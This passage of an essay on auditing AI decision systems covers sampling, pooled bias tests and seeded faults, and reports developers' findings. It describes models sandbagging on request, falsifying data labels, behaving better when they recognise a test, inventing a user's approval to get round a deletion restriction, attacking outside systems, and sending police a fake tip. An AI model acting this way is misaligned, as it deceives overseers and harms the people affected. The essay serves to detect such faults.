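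The result also depends on which faults the auditor plants. Reviewers may flag every refusal letter that cites a nonexistent policy clause and still miss one that slightly overstates a plumber's findings. The auditor should plant faults of several degrees of subtlety and report c for each degree. Anyone who deliberately designs a fault will probably try to make it look reasonable, so c for the subtlest faults is the most relevant.

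### Faults where outcomes are late or missing

An audit that relies on outcomes can miss a fault completely if the fault affects decisions that rarely have a known outcome. Suppose the insurer's 50,000 decisions include 50 claims that the model refused for invented reasons. If customers appeal 11.5% of refusals, as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, there is a 99.8% chance that they appeal at least one of the 50. If the fault affects only small claims, and customers appeal 1% of those refusals, the chance is about 40%. If only one appeal succeeded, the refusal would look like an ordinary mistake.

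Faults that an audit would miss can also arise without anyone planning them. A vendor usually improves its model by studying the errors that clients report, so faults are more likely to survive where clients never learn of them. Late outcomes also delay detection. If a model makes 1,000 decisions a month and the first outcome arrives after eighteen months, a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 decisions will have affected about 18 customers by then. The vendor may also have replaced the model, in which case the outcomes will apply to a version that nobody uses.

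Random expert review avoids this problem because the sample doesn't depend on who appealed. The review works much better if the auditor divides the log by how likely each decision is to get an outcome. If the fault occurs only among the 5% of decisions that almost never get one, it affects 2% of that group. Reviewing 150 random decisions from the group would then give a 95% chance of catching it, the same as reviewing 3,000 random decisions from the whole log. These figures assume that the experts can see the fault in the file. If they make the same mistake as the model, c is close to zero.

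### A slight tilt toward one side

Some faults never produce an obvious error. Suppose experts disagree with a model on 10% of insurance claims, which is unremarkable given how often experts disagree with one another. In 6% of claims the model refused and the experts would have paid, and in 4% it paid and they would have refused. The model therefore favours the insurer by a net 2 percentage points. Over 50,000 claims, it would refuse 1,000 more than the experts would.

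If the model had no tilt, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The auditor can therefore test for a tilt by comparing the two counts, a and b:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

A z of about 2 or more is unlikely to be chance. One client's 400 reviews would typically produce 24 disagreements in one direction and 16 in the other, so z is 8/√40, or about 1.3. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The evidence becomes much stronger when clients of the same vendor combine their counts:

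| Clients | Reviews | Model refused, experts would pay | Model paid, experts would refuse | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 24 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 6.3 |

With all 25 clients, the odds against getting this result by chance are more than a billion to one. A large insurer on its own would have about an 80% chance of detecting the tilt if it reviewed 2,000 of its claims, which would take 500 hours at fifteen minutes each. A small hospital may not have 2,000 suitable cases.

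A high z shows that the model and the experts differ in a consistent direction, but the experts may be the biased ones. The auditor can check by having the experts also review an equal number of decisions that employees made without the model, and not telling them which decisions are which. Suppose the experts disagree with the employees as often as with the model, but evenly in both directions. With 10,000 reviews of each, the difference between the model and the employees would have a z of about 4.5, which would suggest that the bias is in the model.

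Pooling can also hide a fault. If the model tilts at only one of the 25 clients, perhaps because of that client's instructions, the combined z is about 0.25. Tilts in opposite directions at different clients can cancel out. The auditor should therefore look at each client's figures as well as the total.

### What pooling would require of competitors

Each client needs to contribute only two numbers, such as 24 and 16. The auditor can use the split-number method for private sums to add them up without seeing any single client's figures. But then the auditor could not spot a tilt at a single client, so each client would have to check its own figures for one.

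Agreeing on what to count is harder. All 25 insurers would have to test the same version of the model, draw random samples in the same way and give their experts the same reference standard. If some insurers' experts judged claims more generously than others, the total could show a bias that didn't come from the model.

Competition law also limits what rivals can tell one another, especially about prices. US authorities once treated certain exchanges of price and cost data in health care as safe if, among other conditions, a third party ran the exchange, the data were over three months old and at least five firms contributed. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, so insurers would need legal advice. Still, US property insurers already share data through third parties, sending loss records to companies such as Verisk, which combine them into industry statistics.

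The bigger obstacle may be clients' motives. An insurer whose model wrongly refuses more claims than it wrongly pays saves money, at least until customers sue, so it has little reason to pay for proof of those errors. State insurance regulators could require insurers to report the counts, since each state can add questions to its examination of an insurer's AI. Hospitals have a better reason to volunteer, because a model that misses sepsis harms their own patients. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model have shown that hospitals can run the same study without exchanging records. Clients in every domain should also make sure their vendor contracts let them share test results.

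### What developers have found

Most published evidence about deliberate faults comes from the developers of large models, who look for them in software work and staged tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when testers told it to do badly. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have assumed Astra knew less. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows what it can do but provides little evidence of what it does unasked.

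Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra before its release, looked for deception that nobody had requested. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. An audit of 3,000 random decisions would have a 92% chance of catching a fault as common as Astra's, even if reviewers recognised only half the instances.

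But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Astra mentioned a test in only 9.6% of cases when OpenAI had it continue 54,218 coding tasks from employees' real work. Realistic material seems to make such mentions less common, although the two sets of tests differed in other ways. These figures leave out cases where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. Anthropic found internal signs of such unwritten suspicion in an early version of Mythos 5.1.

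This is a serious weakness of staged honesty tests, but it matters much less for a review of the sealed log. The model made those decisions for real customers before anyone drew the sample, so behaving well in a test would not have helped it. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected a laboratory test, and the fraud came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road.

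Anthropic used Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with more safeguards, to monitor Mythos 5.1 on real work inside the company. It found Mythos 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. An insurer's model could similarly invent an adjuster's approval for a payment. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no independent goal. The monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

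If a fault appears in 0.01% of responses, an auditor would need to review about 30,000 randomly chosen responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. The rate per claim could be higher, because an agent may produce dozens of responses while handling one claim. Automated monitoring also misses faults it doesn't recognise.

Anthropic separately checked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts of tests on dangerous subjects, and its AI grader found no real sign of it. By the rule of three, a rate above about 0.4% is unlikely, provided the grader would have recognised sandbagging. Only 300 of the transcripts came from the ordinary version of Mythos 5.1, so the upper limit for that version alone is about 1%.

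Anthropic acknowledges an inherent limit of simulated investigations, which is that some behaviours are too rare to measure with any feasible number of them. Its audit of Mythos 5.1 ran 4,100 investigations. Even if the audit recognised a behaviour every time it appeared, it had only a 34% chance of catching one that occurs in one out of 10,000 investigations.

### Searching every record

Software can search for rare faults in far more records than people can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake. The search found four incidents. Reviewers would have had to read about 360 million randomly sampled transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The search was practical because an attack on an outside website leaves distinctive traces, whereas a wrongly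 refused claim looks much like a correctly refused one.

An insurer can still try this with an AI judge. Suppose 5 of its 50,000 decisions contain a fault, the judge flags half of such cases, and the experts recognise half of those it flags. The experts then have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75^5) of catching at least one fault, compared with 14% if they reviewed 3,000 random decisions. If the judge also flags 1% of sound decisions, the experts will have to read about 500 files. The auditor should also test the judge on seeded cases, because a judge that shares the model's blind spot might flag none of the five.

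Complete records help only if someone searches them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a tip from a made-up witness about an unsolved murder.

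The company found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A client's contract could set a deadline for searching each month's log, as it does for delivering labels.

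### A limit that users could not see

A vendor can also deliberately make a model worse at a chosen subject. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing the chips that run them. In the first version of the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later revised the card, and such requests now go to one of its Opus models, as do requests caught by Fable 5's other safeguards.

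Anthropic had announced the original policy publicly and said it was meant to avoid speeding up developers who ignored its terms of use. But a customer who got a poor answer could not have told whether the limit was the cause. An insurer or hospital would hardly ever make such a request, but the case is still relevant because a limit like this would barely change an average score. If a subject accounts for 0.5% of a client's requests and accuracy on it falls from 95% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. The auditor should ask the vendor for a written list of every subject on which it restricts the model and test those subjects separately.

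### The case for ordinary error

At an error rate of 3%, the insurer's model makes about 1,500 ordinary mistakes in 50,000 decisions, while a deliberate fault at 0.01% adds only five. Unclear instructions may also explain much of what looks deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises that the model could not solve easily. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

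Current models also seem to have difficulty keeping a deliberate fault rare. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a particular action 1% of the time, it never managed this without help in 4,000 attempts. A conventional sepsis model that turns test results into a score can't tell when it is being audited, and any deliberate fault in it would have to come from people.

People do have motives, however. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million after admitting that an opioid maker had paid it to design alerts that would encourage doctors to prescribe opioids. No AI was involved, but each clinic saw only its own alerts, which looked like ordinary medical advice. Pooled reviews are good at finding this kind of slight bias.

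The evidence on deliberate faults in large models comes mainly from coding and staged tests, so it can't be used to estimate their rate in underwriting, legal review or hospital care. Such faults may be very rare in those fields, or they may be undocumented because few clients have looked. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, all of which would matter in an insurer's claims department. For now, a client should spend most of its budget on random expert review, which catches both accidental and deliberate faults. Adding seeded cases and tallying who benefits from each error costs little more.

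### Telling intent from incompetence

OpenAI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether a mistake was honest or strategic. The auditor first needs to establish whether the model can do the task, and can often find out by asking it neutral questions about the same file.

The auditor can then test whether errors depend on how hard a claim is or on who benefits. Suppose the vendor's parent company owns a repair firm. The auditor takes 300 claim files and makes two copies of each, identical except that one names this firm on the invoice and the other names a competitor. In 18 pairs the model approves only the invoice from the parent company's firm, and in 4 it approves only the competitor's. By chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 tries. Incompetence alone would affect both copies equally. But the result doesn't prove that anyone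 intended the bias, because the model may have learned it from old files in which adjusters favoured that firm.

Auditors can also learn from changing the model's reasons to misbehave. Apollo repeated its test of Astra with prompts explaining that inaccurate labels would harm the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Astra could evidently have labelled the data correctly in the earlier test too, and its behaviour depended on what it thought the consequences would be.

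Some faults fall between intent and accident. Anthropic traced its models' attacks on outside systems to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A claims model might similarly interpret every doubtful report in whichever way lets it close the file. To find out whether people at the vendor wanted that result, an investigator needs access to the training data, the instructions and the staff. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, this kind of access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, far more than most clients could arrange for one suspicious pattern.

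Often the client doesn't need to know whether a fault was deliberate. A customer whose claim the model wrongly refused is owed the same money either way, and a hospital should suspend a model that misses too many sepsis cases even if nobody intended it. The contract can tie the vendor's obligations to results, for example by requiring a correction whenever pooled reviews show a net tilt of more than 1 point with a z-score above 3.

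Intent matters when it would change what the auditor does next. An accidental fault in one type of claim gives little reason to distrust the rest of the vendor's work. If the vendor planted the fault, the auditor should recheck every figure the vendor supplied, and the client should call its lawyers. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the auditor should discard the staged results and rely on the log.
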